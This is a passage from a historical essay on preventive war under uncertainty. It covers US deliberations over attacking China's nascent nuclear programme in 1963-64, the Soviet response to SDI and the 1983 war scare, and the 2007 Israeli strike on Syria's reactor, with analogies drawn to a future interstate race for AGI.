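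These motives can work together. A leader who wants to remove a regime for several reasons will require less evidence for each one and will have little interest in alternatives. According to The Nation's *George Tenet's Evasions*, Tenet complains that the administration never seriously considered options other than full-scale war, or thought through what would follow it. One such option was to continue inspections, backed by the threat of force. Leaders examined the danger of inaction closely but paid much less attention to warnings about the occupation, even though these concerned the worst consequences of the war.

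If weapons were a secondary motive, we can learn little from the invasion about how doubt affects leaders, but it is a reason to look at who already wants a confrontation. Buck points out that the group that wanted to overthrow Saddam was only one of several competing factions before September 11, and that the attacks helped it prevail even though Iraq had no part in them. Buck expects that a shocking AI incident could likewise empower people whose wider views it seemed to confirm. Officials who already wanted to confront China might then find it easier to argue for sabotaging Chinese laboratories, even if the incident had begun in an American one.

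## China's first bomb, 1963 to 1964: an attack considered and declined

China exploded its first atomic bomb on 16 October 1964 at Lop Nur, a test site in the western region of Xinjiang. American leaders had spent almost two years discussing whether to prevent this by force, but they let it happen. Unlike Iraq in 2003, China was building the weapon, and American officials knew it. They were unsure when the bomb would be ready, where China was making it and how China would behave once it had one.

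### What Washington feared

President Kennedy was among those most worried about a Chinese bomb. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) reconstructs the deliberations from declassified American records. In January 1963 the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, told CIA director John McCone that Kennedy thought a nuclear China would upset world politics so badly that it would be "intolerable". Kennedy expected China to be America's main antagonist from the late 1960s on. Yet nobody had given him a thorough analysis of what a Chinese bomb would change.

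American officials saw several dangers in a Chinese bomb. *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964 Part II* (Burr, 2014) collects many of their papers. In 1961 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the American armed services, predicted that the bomb would make China more "truculent and militant". The Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organisation working for the Pentagon, warned in 1962 that China might escalate a conflict to the point of using nuclear weapons. State Department officials worried more that Asian governments would see China as the coming power and loosen their ties with Washington. India and Japan might also build their own bombs. Secretary of State Dean Rusk said in late 1963 that China accounted for 95 percent of the American interest in a nonproliferation agreement.

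Other analysts were calmer. In its 1962 studies for the Air Force, RAND expected Chinese policy to remain cautious. In May 1963 the State Department's intelligence bureau, INR, predicted that China's weakness and the risk of nuclear retaliation would keep it from rash military action. Kennedy's government had these reassuring forecasts available before it asked Moscow for help against China that summer.

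### The wrong kind of bomb

A country can fuel an atomic bomb with plutonium, which it makes in a reactor, or with highly enriched uranium. American analysts assumed that China would use plutonium, as every earlier nuclear power had for its first bomb. In March 1963 a U-2 spy plane from Taiwan photographed a guarded complex at Baotou in northern China. The complex processed uranium, but it resembled a French plutonium plant, and the analysts concluded that it contained a small reactor.

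The uranium for China's first bomb came from a plant at Lanzhou, which pumped uranium gas through many stages of barriers to concentrate the type a bomb needs. American officials estimated that the building could hold about 1,800 stages, fewer than the 4,000 needed to make bomb fuel. Taiwan's intelligence service reported that the plant was already active in 1963, but apparently nobody in Washington believed it. By mid-January 1964 the plant had produced its first satisfactory bomb-grade uranium.

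In August 1964 satellite photographs revealed a tower and places for instruments at Lop Nur. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Considered ’64 Bombing to Keep China Nuclear-Free* quotes the CIA calling it "almost certainly a nuclear testing site", which could be ready within two months. But the intelligence estimate of 26 August also predicted that China would not test a bomb until after the end of 1964. The analysts thought that Baotou was China's only working source of plutonium and that it could not supply enough for a bomb before mid-1965. A week before the estimate, Chinese workers had assembled the first test bomb to check its design.

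The analysts admitted that it would be odd to prepare a test site so long before having anything to test, but suggested that work might have to start early because Lop Nur was so remote. They still assumed that the bomb would use plutonium. Allen Whiting, INR's China specialist, didn't believe the Chinese would put up a tower unless they were about to use it. He had also read an agent's report that Premier Zhou Enlai had told Mali's president to expect a test in October. Two scientific advisers, Albert and Richard Latter, told the CIA that it was wrong to assume a plutonium bomb.

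On 15 October the CIA withdrew its August judgement and said that a test could come at any time and probably would within six to eight months. The test took place the next day. On 17 October McCone told the National Security Council that the Lanzhou plant was unfinished and would not operate for another two or three years (McCone, 1964, *Memorandum for the Record*). Within days of the test, American scientists had found uranium in its radioactive debris.

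In 1964 CIA analysts couldn't find enough plutonium for a Chinese bomb and wrongly inferred that China would be slow to build one. American analysts were also too certain about Iraq in 2002, but they overestimated the threat, inferring from their failure to find weapons that Iraq was hiding them. An analyst who assumes that AGI requires a particular design or a certain amount of computing power could underestimate a rival as the CIA underestimated China.

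### The approach to Moscow

The Soviet Union had helped China's nuclear programme in the 1950s, but the two governments quarrelled and Moscow began withdrawing its help in 1959. Kennedy hoped Moscow would now join him in stopping the programme. At a White House meeting in June 1963, William Foster, the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, said that the two powers together could handle the Chinese "even if it required an accidental drop on their facilities". A Pentagon paper prepared for talks in Moscow listed joint steps ranging from political persuasion to American and Soviet air strikes.

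Kennedy sent the diplomat Averell Harriman to Moscow in July to negotiate a ban on most nuclear tests. In a telegram of 15 July, he told Harriman to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act to limit or prevent Chinese nuclear development or would "accept U.S. action aimed in this direction". Historians disagree about whether Kennedy was considering an attack or only political pressure. McGeorge Bundy later described the White House discussions of preventive action as mere talk. The plans that Burr and Richelson found make Bundy's account hard to accept, although they do not prove that Kennedy would have ordered an attack.

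Khrushchev was not interested. He told Harriman that nuclear weapons would make China "more restrained", because those who lacked them shouted the loudest. He also had a political reason to refuse, since a leak about plans against a fellow communist state would have embarrassed him throughout the communist world.

Soviet diplomats also objected to Washington's plan for a NATO missile force, which would give West Germany a part in decisions about nuclear weapons. The Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, complained in May that the plan made the Chinese problem harder to discuss. Kennedy suggested giving up the missile force in return for a nonproliferation agreement. Rusk objected that America's allies were too deeply involved, and Kennedy did not press the point, so Washington never learned whether this concession would have changed Moscow's answer.

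### Military plans

In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs listed ways of forcing China to accept a test ban, including sabotage, a blockade, air raids on nuclear sites, a South Korean invasion of North Korea and the use of a small nuclear weapon against a Chinese target. But Curtis LeMay, then their acting chairman, called it "unrealistic to use overt military force". He doubted that China would keep an agreement it signed under threat, and he expected unilateral action to bring retaliation. The chiefs thought an attack would be much safer with Soviet approval.

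A few days after Khrushchev's refusal, the Pentagon asked the chiefs to plan a non-nuclear air attack anyway. They completed the plan in December. It required so many flights that they proposed studying a nuclear attack on the same sites. Civilian officials seem to have ignored the proposal.

Taiwan offered a less visible method. In September 1963 Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of its ruler, proposed that the United States help Taiwanese commandos reach the nuclear sites. Kennedy asked whether 300 to 500 men could fly to Baotou without the Chinese shooting down their planes. He wanted better intelligence before acting, to avoid repeating the Bay of Pigs, the failed landing in Cuba that he had approved in 1961. The two governments set up a group to study raids. Even a successful raid on Baotou would have left the Lanzhou plant intact.

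### Robert Johnson's two studies

While others made these plans, Robert Johnson, an East Asia specialist on the State Department's Policy Planning Council, examined what a Chinese bomb would change. He circulated a study of about 100 pages in October 1963, a month before Kennedy's assassination, and Kennedy probably never saw it.

Johnson reasoned from the difference in strength between the two countries. American forces could strike China, but China could not strike the United States for many years. If China used a nuclear weapon first, it would invite a reply it could not survive or match. He therefore expected Chinese leaders to keep their few bombs to deter attacks on their own territory, and to continue supporting revolutions and testing American resolve in small border conflicts. The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017) quotes his conclusion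 that even intercontinental missiles would not "eliminate this basic asymmetry".

Johnson took the political effects more seriously. Some Asian governments might give in to China out of fear, and others might seek their own bombs. He thought Washington could deal with this by reassuring its friends and keeping enough non-nuclear forces nearby to respond to small attacks. Robert Komer, who worked for McGeorge Bundy, saw at once that if Johnson was right that China would stay cautious, the United States had less reason to attack.

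George Rathjens of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency later criticised Johnson's conclusion that the danger did not justify great political costs or military risks, in a paper described in Burr's *The United States, China, and the Bomb*. He argued that losing its two or three largest cities would hurt the United States far more than a similar loss would hurt China. A weaker country might then deter a stronger one with only a few weapons. Johnson had compared the two sides' capabilities, which does not show how much loss each would accept.

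In April 1964 Johnson completed a second study, on how an attack could be carried out. He considered an American air raid, a Taiwanese air raid, sabotage by agents inside China and a parachute drop of Taiwanese saboteurs. An American raid would need too many flights, Taiwan lacked the aircraft for its own raid, and there were no suitable agents. A team of 100 parachutists could badly damage a site but not completely destroy it, and hitting several sites at nearly the same time would be difficult.

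Johnson acknowledged that destroying China's programme would remove India's immediate reason for building a bomb. But he thought American intelligence might have missed some facilities, and that even a successful attack would delay the programme by only four or five years. China would probably rebuild underground with better air defences. It might also retaliate against Taiwan or American bases and use propaganda to present the attack as an attempt to keep non-white countries weak. He favoured force only as part of a response to major Chinese aggression.

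His warning about missed facilities was more justified than he knew. In June 1964 he said the Lanzhou plant might be impossible to complete, but it had produced its first bomb-grade uranium more than four months earlier.

### The decision of September 1964

By September 1964 officials expected a test soon, despite the August estimate. On 15 September Rusk, McCone, McGeorge Bundy and the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, met for lunch at the State Department. McCone wanted to send a U-2 over Lop Nur to find out more about the date. According to McCone, Rusk replied that the date did not matter to him, because the test was inevitable and he knew of no political action he would take based on it. McCone answered with a list of possible uses for the information, which included contacting Soviet leaders, consulting allies and leaking stories to the press, but not attacking China.

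The four advisers decided it would be better to let China test its bomb than to take "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action". They left open the option of attacking the nuclear sites if war broke out with China for other reasons. They also wanted to ask Moscow again about a joint warning or even a joint attack. President Johnson approved these recommendations the same day.

The argument continued among officials who may not have known of the decision. Komer described a planning lunch on 17 September in a memo that the State Department published alongside McCone's. At the lunch, Henry Rowen of the Pentagon accused his colleagues of thinking only about the next few years. He pointed out how much Soviet power had grown in the 15 years since the first Soviet test, and thought China might behave more recklessly than the Soviet Union had. He argued that a limited air raid on two installations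 could delay the programme by two to five years, and that China might prefer to say nothing if the United States attacked secretly.

Robert Johnson replied that China was far weaker than the Soviet Union had been in 1949. Walt Rostow, his superior, thought that nuclear weapons made countries more cautious. He noted that the Soviet Union had acted more carefully over Berlin from 1959 to 1961 than in 1948 and 1949, before it had a substantial arsenal. Rostow and Komer also asked whether an American attack would encourage Egypt to bomb Israel's nuclear facilities. Several people said that Rowen had combined the best case for an attack with the worst case for inaction, and Komer reported that Rowen "gladly conceded the point".

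McGeorge Bundy made the second approach to Moscow over lunch with Dobrynin on 25 September. Dobrynin indicated that his government already took the Chinese bomb for granted and thought it would have only a psychological effect in Asia. He also mentioned that the Soviet Union still had a treaty of alliance with China.

### Why the United States held back

The low estimate of the bomb's military value best explains why an attack came to seem unnecessary. Rowen expected a raid to delay the bomb by two to five years, and Robert Johnson expected four or five. Their main disagreement was about how much harm China could do with the bomb, and therefore how much a delay was worth. In the earlier arithmetic, Johnson's first study gave reasons to lower the expected loss from a Chinese bomb, while his second gave reasons to lower the attack's chance of success and expect more harm from attacking.

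It is harder to show that these studies persuaded the president. Rusk liked the first one and sent President Johnson a short summary of both in the spring of 1964, but no record of the president's reaction survives. McGeorge Bundy complained in April that a related paper "defused the issue too much". This evidence does not support The Diplomat's claim that a State Department study prevented a nuclear war.

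Doubt about finding and destroying every facility was a reason not to attack, but it did not decide the matter by itself. Rowen thought a raid was technically feasible, and even a perfect one would only have delayed a government determined to have the bomb. The doubt mattered more because officials already thought the benefits of an attack would be small. Leaders who believed that China's first bomb would give it a decisive advantage might have attacked despite the same poor odds.

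President Johnson probably decided against an attack mainly because he feared escalation. He was trying to keep the conflict in Vietnam from becoming a war with China. Even as he sent far more American forces to Vietnam in 1965, he avoided steps that might bring China in. His advisers could not predict how China would retaliate, but they were confident that an unprovoked attack would create a serious risk of war.

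Without Soviet support, an attack would have been riskier and the United States would have faced world opinion alone. The September decision also qualifies the claim that officials thought the bomb hardly mattered, because advisers who were entirely comfortable with it would not have proposed asking the Soviet Union about a joint attack. They thought the danger tolerable compared with the consequences of attacking alone, and some might have judged differently if Moscow had agreed to join the attack.

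The November presidential election gave Johnson another reason for caution, since he was campaigning as the candidate of peace against the more hawkish Barry Goldwater. Officials approved and then cancelled a U-2 flight over Lop Nur, mainly because they feared an incident in the month before the vote. Burr and Richelson doubt that anyone can establish how far the election affected the decision not to attack. Johnson did allow the approach to Dobrynin during the campaign, though he may have expected it to fail.

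Confident judgements produced more of the restraint than uncertainty did. Officials were fairly sure that China would remain much weaker than the United States, that it would behave cautiously and that an unprovoked attack would be dangerous. Uncertainty about the targets strengthened the case against attacking. Uncertainty about the date of the test made little difference, because Rusk did not intend to act on the date. The White House was most interested in force in early 1963, when officials least understood the consequences of a Chinese bomb. Kennedy and Johnson were different men, so better analysis cannot explain the whole shift away from force, but the sequence gives little support to the idea that doubt about a threat is enough to restrain leaders.

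Waiting was also less dangerous for the United States than it might be in a race for AGI. One test would not give China an arsenal, so Washington could put off an attack until China's behaviour justified one, and would still be much stronger. A country behind its rival in a race for AGI would not have that reassurance. Officials had also lived with nuclear weapons for 19 years and could study how the Soviet Union had behaved after getting them. Weisiger argues that AGI would bring limited military gains, much as Robert Johnson argued about China's bomb, but nobody has yet seen how a state behaves after building AGI.

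### What the forecasts got right and wrong

RAND, INR and Robert Johnson were right about China's general behaviour. On the day of the test, China promised never to use nuclear weapons first. It fought the Soviet Union on their border in 1969 and invaded Vietnam in 1979, but with conventional forces, and the bomb did not lead to the campaign of conquest that some officials had feared. These analysts knew no more about China's secret plants than the alarmists did, but they based their forecast on China's weakness and past caution, so the mistakes about plutonium had little effect on its accuracy.

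The most frightening forecasts exaggerated how quickly China's arsenal would grow. A Pentagon paper written nine days before the test predicted that China would be able to destroy San Francisco, Chicago, New York and Washington by 1975, and that by 1980 any serious conflict with China might kill 100 million Americans. China did not test a missile over a full intercontinental range until 1980. In 1965 naval intelligence thought China would be able to launch missiles from submarines within a few years, but the first such test came in the early 1980s.

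Most of Asia reacted calmly, as the State Department had hoped, but Taiwan's ruler, Chiang Kai-shek, demanded attacks on the nuclear sites before China could deliver its bombs. Rowen had warned that India could have a nuclear weapon within a year. India did not test a nuclear device until 1974, but he and Robert Johnson had been right to worry that China's bomb would encourage India to build one.

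According to Komer's memo, Rowen also warned in September 1964 that China might share nuclear weapons technology more freely than the United States or the Soviet Union, and said it had already hinted at this to Egypt. Historians have overlooked this warning. Burr writes that, as far as anyone can tell, no American official foresaw China's apparent role in later decades as a supplier of such technology.

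Soviet forecasts were no more accurate than American ones. Dobrynin had told Bundy that Chinese nuclear weapons had no importance against the Soviet Union. But in August 1969, during fighting on the Sino-Soviet border, Moscow threatened to attack China's nuclear facilities, though it remains uncertain whether it meant to carry out the threat.

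## The Soviet response to the Strategic Defense Initiative, 1983 to 1987

On 23 March 1983 President Reagan proposed a defence that would "intercept and destroy" Soviet nuclear missiles in flight. According to Time's *Reagan for the Defense*, he asked the scientists who had given the country nuclear weapons to find a way to make those weapons "impotent and obsolete". His government turned the idea into a research programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics nicknamed Star Wars. Soviet leaders had to respond to a technology that the Americans could not yet build and might never be able to, whereas American officials in 1964 had known that China's bomb would work.

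### Why an imperfect shield could matter

Reagan (1983), in *Announcement of Strategic Defense Initiative*, acknowledged that the threat of retaliation had prevented nuclear war for more than three decades, but he wanted to replace that threat with missile defenses. He also admitted that combining such defenses with offensive weapons could look aggressive.

Soviet leaders immediately accused the United States of trying to remove their ability to retaliate after an American first strike, Podvig writes in *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* Even a leaky shield could remove much of that ability. Suppose the Soviet Union had 10,000 warheads and the shield could stop 90 percent of those launched. If the Soviet Union launched them all, 1,000 would get through and destroy the United States. If the United States struck first and destroyed 95 percent of the Soviet warheads, only 50 of the remaining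 500 would get through. Fifty nuclear explosions would still be a catastrophe, but Soviet planners could not be sure that the prospect would deter every American president in every crisis.

American intelligence agencies reasoned the same way about Soviet defences. In an estimate that Podvig quotes, they judged that Soviet leaders would have little confidence in their missile defences against a full American attack but would value them against a weakened American retaliation.

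Other new American weapons made SDI look more dangerous. According to Miles's *The War Scare That Wasn’t*, leaders of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, most feared that accurate new missiles would destroy most of the Soviet arsenal and SDI would stop the rest. Soviet foreign minister Andrei Gromyko later told his American counterpart that the threat was "clear almost to the point of being primitive".

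### A question neither side could answer

The best time to destroy a missile is in the first few minutes of flight, when its engines burn brightly and it still carries all its warheads. To hit missiles at that stage, the United States would have needed lasers or interceptors in orbit that could find and destroy hundreds of them within minutes. Nobody could test such a system at full scale, so even its builders would have had to guess from partial tests how it would perform.

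According to *The Strategic Offense Initiative* in Physics Today, recent experiments with beam weapons had encouraged Reagan, but his speech started a loud public dispute in the United States about whether the plan was feasible. In his diary on the day of the speech, he wrote that the plan might take 20 years or more.

Soviet engineers had a reason to doubt SDI from their own work. In the 1970s they had tried to develop powerful lasers for missile defence in a programme called Terra-3, which ended in 1978 because the lasers could not stop a warhead. But the Americans might still succeed where they had failed. According to the Center for History and New Media, the United States had spent more than $60 billion on SDI by the end of the century without producing a working system, but nobody could have known this in 1983.

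### What the scientists concluded

Soviet leaders protested loudly against SDI in public but did little about it at first. Podvig studied the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a senior adviser on the defence industry to the Communist Party's Central Committee. The papers include agendas for about 20 meetings that the Military Industrial Commission, which oversaw weapons development, held in the third quarter of 1983. Podvig found no meeting devoted to anything he could link to Reagan's proposal. In August 1983 Moscow proposed a treaty banning weapons in space and stopped testing its own anti-satellite weapons, but he traces both steps mainly to earlier efforts. The United States did not formally establish SDI until January 1984, so Soviet analysts had little to assess before then.

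The commission asked a group of scientists, officers and industry representatives, led by the physicist Evgeny Velikhov, to evaluate lasers and other directed-energy weapons. The group concluded that nobody was likely to deploy even prototypes before about 2000.

Velikhov also worked on a public study with Roald Sagdeev, the head of the Soviet space research institute, and other scientists. Drafts circulated in Moscow in 1983, and a book followed in 1986. Podvig thinks the secret commission almost certainly reached conclusions very similar to the study's. This suggests that the scientists told the public what they told the government, although foreign readers had some reason to suspect propaganda because doubts about SDI suited Soviet diplomacy.

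The date was probably the most useful part of this advice for Soviet leaders, because it meant they had more than a decade to find out whether SDI would work.

### The expensive response of 1985

Despite the scientists' doubts, the Soviet defence industry proposed a huge programme of its own. On 15 July 1985 the party and government approved two large collections of projects. D-20 covered ground-based missile defences, including a new system around Moscow. SK-1000 covered space-based defences and anti-satellite weapons, along with nearly every rocket and satellite then in development. The aim was to have the technology ready by 1995 in case the Soviet Union needed a layered shield like Reagan's, but the government did not commit to deploying one.

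Podvig's explanation for the Soviet response has more to do with budgets than with worst-case reasoning. Most of the projects were older than SDI, and ministries could get money for them more easily by presenting them as an answer to Reagan. The defence industry's internal reports had also recommended further research on directed-energy weapons. Some political and military leaders worried that missile defences would be destabilising, but they had no alternative to offer. Podvig thinks Soviet leaders tried to limit SDI partly because they weren't confident they could control their own industry.

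He rejects the popular claim that the cost of competing with SDI helped break the Soviet economy. Few of the projects were new, and most never got beyond research on paper. Soviet cost figures are very unreliable, so he bases his argument mainly on what the industry built and tested.

One of the older projects was Skif, an orbiting laser for attacking satellites. Work on it began in 1976, but by 1984 engineers still had no suitable laser. In 1985 the government ordered them to launch a mock-up as early as 1986. By the time the mock-up was ready, Soviet leaders were more worried about how a weapons test in space would affect arms negotiations. Officials cancelled the experiments that most resembled weapons tests, and the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, approved the launch only at the last moment. The rocket worked on 15 May 1987, but a software error kept the spacecraft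 from reaching orbit. By September all work on its successor had stopped.

Soviet officials also learned how difficult a missile shield was to build by trying to build one. By 1987 they expected much less from the Moscow system and its successors than they had in 1985, and engineers could not realistically meet the specifications the military had written for missile defences. A state with its own advanced AI laboratories might similarly learn about a rival's prospects from its own work.

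### Reykjavik and the cheaper response

Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in March 1985, met Reagan at Reykjavik in October 1986. Gorbachev offered large cuts in offensive weapons but withdrew the offer when Reagan refused to confine SDI research to the laboratory. Yonas, in *It's Laboratory or Goodbye*, attributes what happened there to deception, missed opportunities and misunderstandings. He was SDI's first chief scientist, so he has a personal interest in how people remember the program.

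Two days after the summit, the Politburo asked for faster work on ways to defeat an American shield. Engineers proposed several changes to Soviet missiles:

- new engines that would burn for a shorter time, leaving less time to attack the missile
- rotation and heat-absorbing material, to stop a laser from burning through the missile's skin
- decoys and manoeuvrable warheads
- several second stages on one missile, so that an SS-18 would split into eight targets early in its flight

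A separate programme, Kontseptsiya-R, included weapons to attack the shield's satellites. Soviet officials estimated that it would cost about 5 percent as much as D-20 and less than 1 percent as much as SK-1000. Most of the countermeasures used proven technology.

The Soviet government approved plans to counter the Strategic Defense Initiative in August 1987 but never made the planned changes to its missiles. The changes were intended in case arms talks failed or the United States withdrew from the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. Engineers could build them into the next generation of missiles, which was not due until the mid-1990s. Even a late response would probably have worked, so the Soviet Union was not running out of time to act.

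Since the talks resumed, Moscow had insisted it could not reduce its offensive weapons unless the United States limited its defences. On 28 February 1987 Gorbachev announced he would accept a separate agreement on intermediate-range missiles in Europe. He and Reagan signed it in Washington that December. The two governments continued to discuss missile defence, but Podvig writes that the Soviet Union had effectively dropped its objection.

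Podvig argues that having countermeasures gave Soviet leaders the confidence to pursue arms reductions. The dates support this only partly, because Gorbachev's announcement came about five months before the Defence Council received the finished plans. But officials had already described many of the measures in a January memo, and had even considered what to do if both countries halved their arsenals and the United States then withdrew from all the treaties. Gorbachev also had a reason to sign that did not depend on SDI. The agreement would remove American Pershing II missiles from West Germany, and Soviet leaders feared these missiles could hit Soviet territory with very little warning.

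### Fear of a surprise attack

Soviet leaders could be patient about a shield that might exist in 2000 and still fear an attack much sooner. In 1981, two years before Reagan's speech, the KGB and its East German counterpart, the Stasi, began developing RYaN (from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack"), a system to detect preparations for a Western nuclear attack. In *Forecasting Nuclear War*, Schaefer, Jones and Fischer connect it to fear of a "decapitation" strike, which would kill Soviet leaders before they could order retaliation. The National Security Archive (2018) published a secret speech in which Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, made detecting such preparations the agency's "main objective". Andropov was leading the Soviet Union when Reagan announced his plan.

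The KGB's list from November 1984, available in translation from the Wilson Center Digital Archive, sets out the warning signs its officers were looking for. Miles describes some of the signs: unusually full car parks at government buildings, blood drives, museums closing to move their contents, and mass slaughter of livestock. The final list, completed in 1986, had 292 signs. If each had a 1 percent chance of appearing on an ordinary day, about three would appear every day. According to Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain, officers abroad also had to report alarming information even when they did not believe it. Leaders in Moscow could therefore receive frightening reports from officers who did not take them seriously.

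Some of the people involved in RYaN had doubts about it. The KGB received funding for 300 new RYaN posts, but Unredacted (2014) finds hints in Stasi documents that KGB and Stasi officers worried about a lack of "clear-headedness". Markus Wolf, who ran East German foreign intelligence, later called RYaN a "burdensome waste of time".

### The dispute over Able Archer

From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in which headquarters staff rehearsed the use of nuclear weapons. Relations with the Soviet Union were already very bad. Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner in September, killing all 269 people on board, and the first Pershing II missiles were about to arrive in West Germany. Gordievsky later said Moscow feared the exercise might hide preparations for a real attack.

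The case that the danger was serious relies heavily on Leonard Perroots, who ran intelligence for the US Air Force in Europe. In a 1989 memo he wrote that the Soviet 4th Air Army had gone on an alert that included "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". He had advised against raising the American alert level in response, and later wondered what might have happened if he had recommended raising it. In 1990 a presidential advisory board concluded that at least some Soviet forces appeared to have been preparing to preempt or answer a NATO attack. The National Security Archive (2025) also cites a complaint in a Soviet General Staff article from February 1984 that NATO's exercises had become difficult to distinguish from preparations for war.

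The State Department published Perroots's memo in an official history in 2021 but later quietly removed it, along with the rest of a 15-page appendix. The National Security Archive has republished the missing pages.

Miles argues that Soviet leaders never seriously feared an attack during Able Archer. He points out that the Warsaw Pact ended its alert on 9 November, the day the exercise reached the simulated use of nuclear weapons, when a real attack would have been easiest to hide. The Politburo's next two meetings dealt mostly with domestic matters and did not discuss the exercise. A Stasi spy at NATO headquarters reported no preparations for war. When a Soviet satellite system falsely reported incoming American missiles in September, the officer on duty dismissed the warning and the General Staff immediately agreed.

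Miles also argues that RYaN was still a research project in 1983 and could not have caused a panic. *Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem* (Wolf, 1984) gives some support to this view, since the KGB was still explaining a new detection system to the Stasi nine months after the exercise. But the KGB had sent lists of warning signs to some of its foreign posts in February 1983, so officers could send alarming reports without a finished computer system. *The Mythical War Scare of 1983* (Miles, 2021) responds to people who took Perroots's memo as proof of a near miss.

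The two sides are partly describing different people, since air force commanders in East Germany and Poland could have prepared nuclear weapons for use while the Politburo paid no attention to the Able Archer exercise. Fischer's *The 1983 War Scare in US-Soviet Relations* quotes Gorbachev as saying in 1986 that the early 1980s had been perhaps the most explosive period since the Second World War. But Gorbachev, who was on the Politburo in 1983, also said that the exercise never came to its attention. The evidence that Soviet leaders considered a first strike is weak. There is better evidence that local forces went on an unusual alert, which could have become dangerous if American commanders had responded with an alert of their own.

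Andropov seems to have worried about that kind of accident. In June 1983, he warned the American envoy Averell Harriman that the two countries could reach nuclear war through "miscalculation", according to notes published by the National Security Archive (2013).

SDI therefore raised fears of a distant danger, which the Soviet Union might have been tempted to prevent, while Able Archer raised fears of a surprise attack, which would have called for preemption within hours. A government could similarly be patient about a rival's AI research but panic over a sudden cyberattack that it took for the start of a war.

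### Would the same conditions hold for AI?

SDI is weak evidence that doubt restrains attackers. Bombing American laboratories would have risked immediate nuclear war, so Soviet leaders had a strong reason not to do it even if they were certain the shield would work. It is better evidence of how a government can hedge against a rival's unproven technology. Soviet leaders could hedge because development was slow, they could watch much of the testing, countermeasures were cheap, and they had a secure nuclear arsenal.

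A shield in space would have required new weapons, large rockets and many satellites. A breakthrough in one laboratory could have shortened only part of that work. AI software can spread much faster because a developer can copy an improved model onto suitable computers it already owns. New data centres take years to build, and Mueller expects armies to need years to make good use of AGI. But a model that found a way into an enemy's networks might be useful immediately. If AI systems also sped up their own development, a forecast like Velikhov's could be out of date within months.

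Soviet leaders could also expect to see a shield before it was ready. Its weapons would eventually need tests in the air or in space, and its satellites would have to be in orbit before they could stop an attack. The Soviet government approved an aircraft-launched anti-satellite weapon two weeks after the second American test of a similar one. An AI company, by contrast, can test its most advanced system inside a data centre, where foreign governments may see nothing. The company's commercial products reveal something about its abilities, but a government or company that wanted to surprise a rival could keep its best model secret.

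Cheap countermeasures depended on knowing roughly how the shield would work. A laser has to heat a missile to destroy it, so rotating the missile helps even if the laser's exact power is unknown. The ways an AGI might attack are much harder to list. Keeping nuclear command systems off outside networks, moving missiles around and requiring people to confirm launch orders would help against some of them, but would do little against a weapon that an AGI had yet to invent. A defence against software might also not last as long as one against a laser if the software kept improving.

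The secure arsenal is the condition most likely to hold. It protected the Soviet Union while its scientists studied SDI, and Fearon expects such arsenals to deter even a rival with AGI. China could wait in a similar way, but its arsenal is much smaller than the Soviet one, which leaves it less room for error. States without nuclear weapons would have no such protection.

A country with a secure nuclear arsenal could still be defeated without a war. In July 1981 Andropov told the head of the Stasi that the United States was not willing to start a war, but wanted enough military superiority to "declare checkmate against us without starting a war". The declining state in Fearon's model has the same fear. Leaders who expected AGI to give a rival that kind of advantage might feel pressure to act early, even if they were confident they could retaliate against a nuclear attack.

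## Syria, 2007: two governments, one reactor

Shortly after midnight on 6 September 2007, Israeli aircraft destroyed a nearly finished nuclear reactor at al-Kibar, in the desert of eastern Syria. American officials had studied the same photographs as the Israelis for months and agreed that Syria almost certainly wanted the reactor for nuclear weapons, but President Bush had declined to attack it. The two allies shared most of their evidence, so doubt about Syria cannot by itself explain why only one of them used force.

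### What the photographs showed

According to Makovsky's *The Silent Strike* (2012), agents of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, raided the Vienna home of Ibrahim Othman, the head of Syria's Atomic Energy Commission, in early March 2007. From his computer they took about three dozen colour photographs of the inside of the building, some of which showed North Korean workers. Meir Dagan, the Mossad's director, presented the findings to Prime Minister Ehud Olmert within days and took the photographs to Washington in April.

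American agencies had been suspicious for years without knowing what to look for. Officials told reporters in the *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008) that they had known since 2001 of contacts between North Korean nuclear specialists and senior Syrians. In 2005 they learned of a joint project somewhere in the Dayr az Zawr region. Satellite images showed a large building there, but analysts could see no cooling system, heavy ventilation or large electricity supply that would identify it as a reactor. Syria had also disguised the building's shape with thin outer walls and a false roof.

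The Israeli photographs of the building's interior showed vertical tubes for fuel and control rods running through the top of a steel-lined concrete vessel. The tubes were arranged in the same pattern as at Yongbyon, where North Korea made plutonium. No country except North Korea had built a reactor of this type in 35 years.

Bush ordered his intelligence chiefs to be sure and to keep the matter secret, which were hard to do together. The CIA confirmed that the photographs came from that building by matching the windows, doors and holes in them with satellite images. In Ynetnews' *Ex-CIA director*, Michael Hayden, then the agency's director, recalled that his experts thought someone might have altered the writing on a truck in one picture but found the others authentic. He also asked analysts new to the case to argue that the building was not a reactor, and they answered that it must then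 be a fake reactor.

### Sure of the building, less sure of its purpose

In June, Hayden gave Bush four conclusions, which Woodward (2011) later published. He had high confidence that the building was a reactor and that Syria and North Korea had cooperated on nuclear work for ten years. He had medium confidence that North Korea had built the reactor and low confidence that it was part of a weapons programme.

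To make a plutonium bomb, a country has to obtain uranium fuel, run a reactor, separate the plutonium from the used fuel in a reprocessing plant, and design a device that will explode. American agencies had not found a source of fuel, a reprocessing plant or a team of weapons designers.

Officials said in the 2008 briefing that they believed Syria wanted the plutonium for weapons, and that their confidence was "low" because they had little physical evidence. The reactor had no power lines and was poorly suited to research. Hayden (2011) writes that the CIA could think of no other use for it, so he told the president that al-Kibar was part of a weapons programme.

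A president could easily hear "low confidence" as "probably not". Woodward reports that Hayden worded his presentation to discourage an attack. Hayden denies this and says intelligence officers do not do that.

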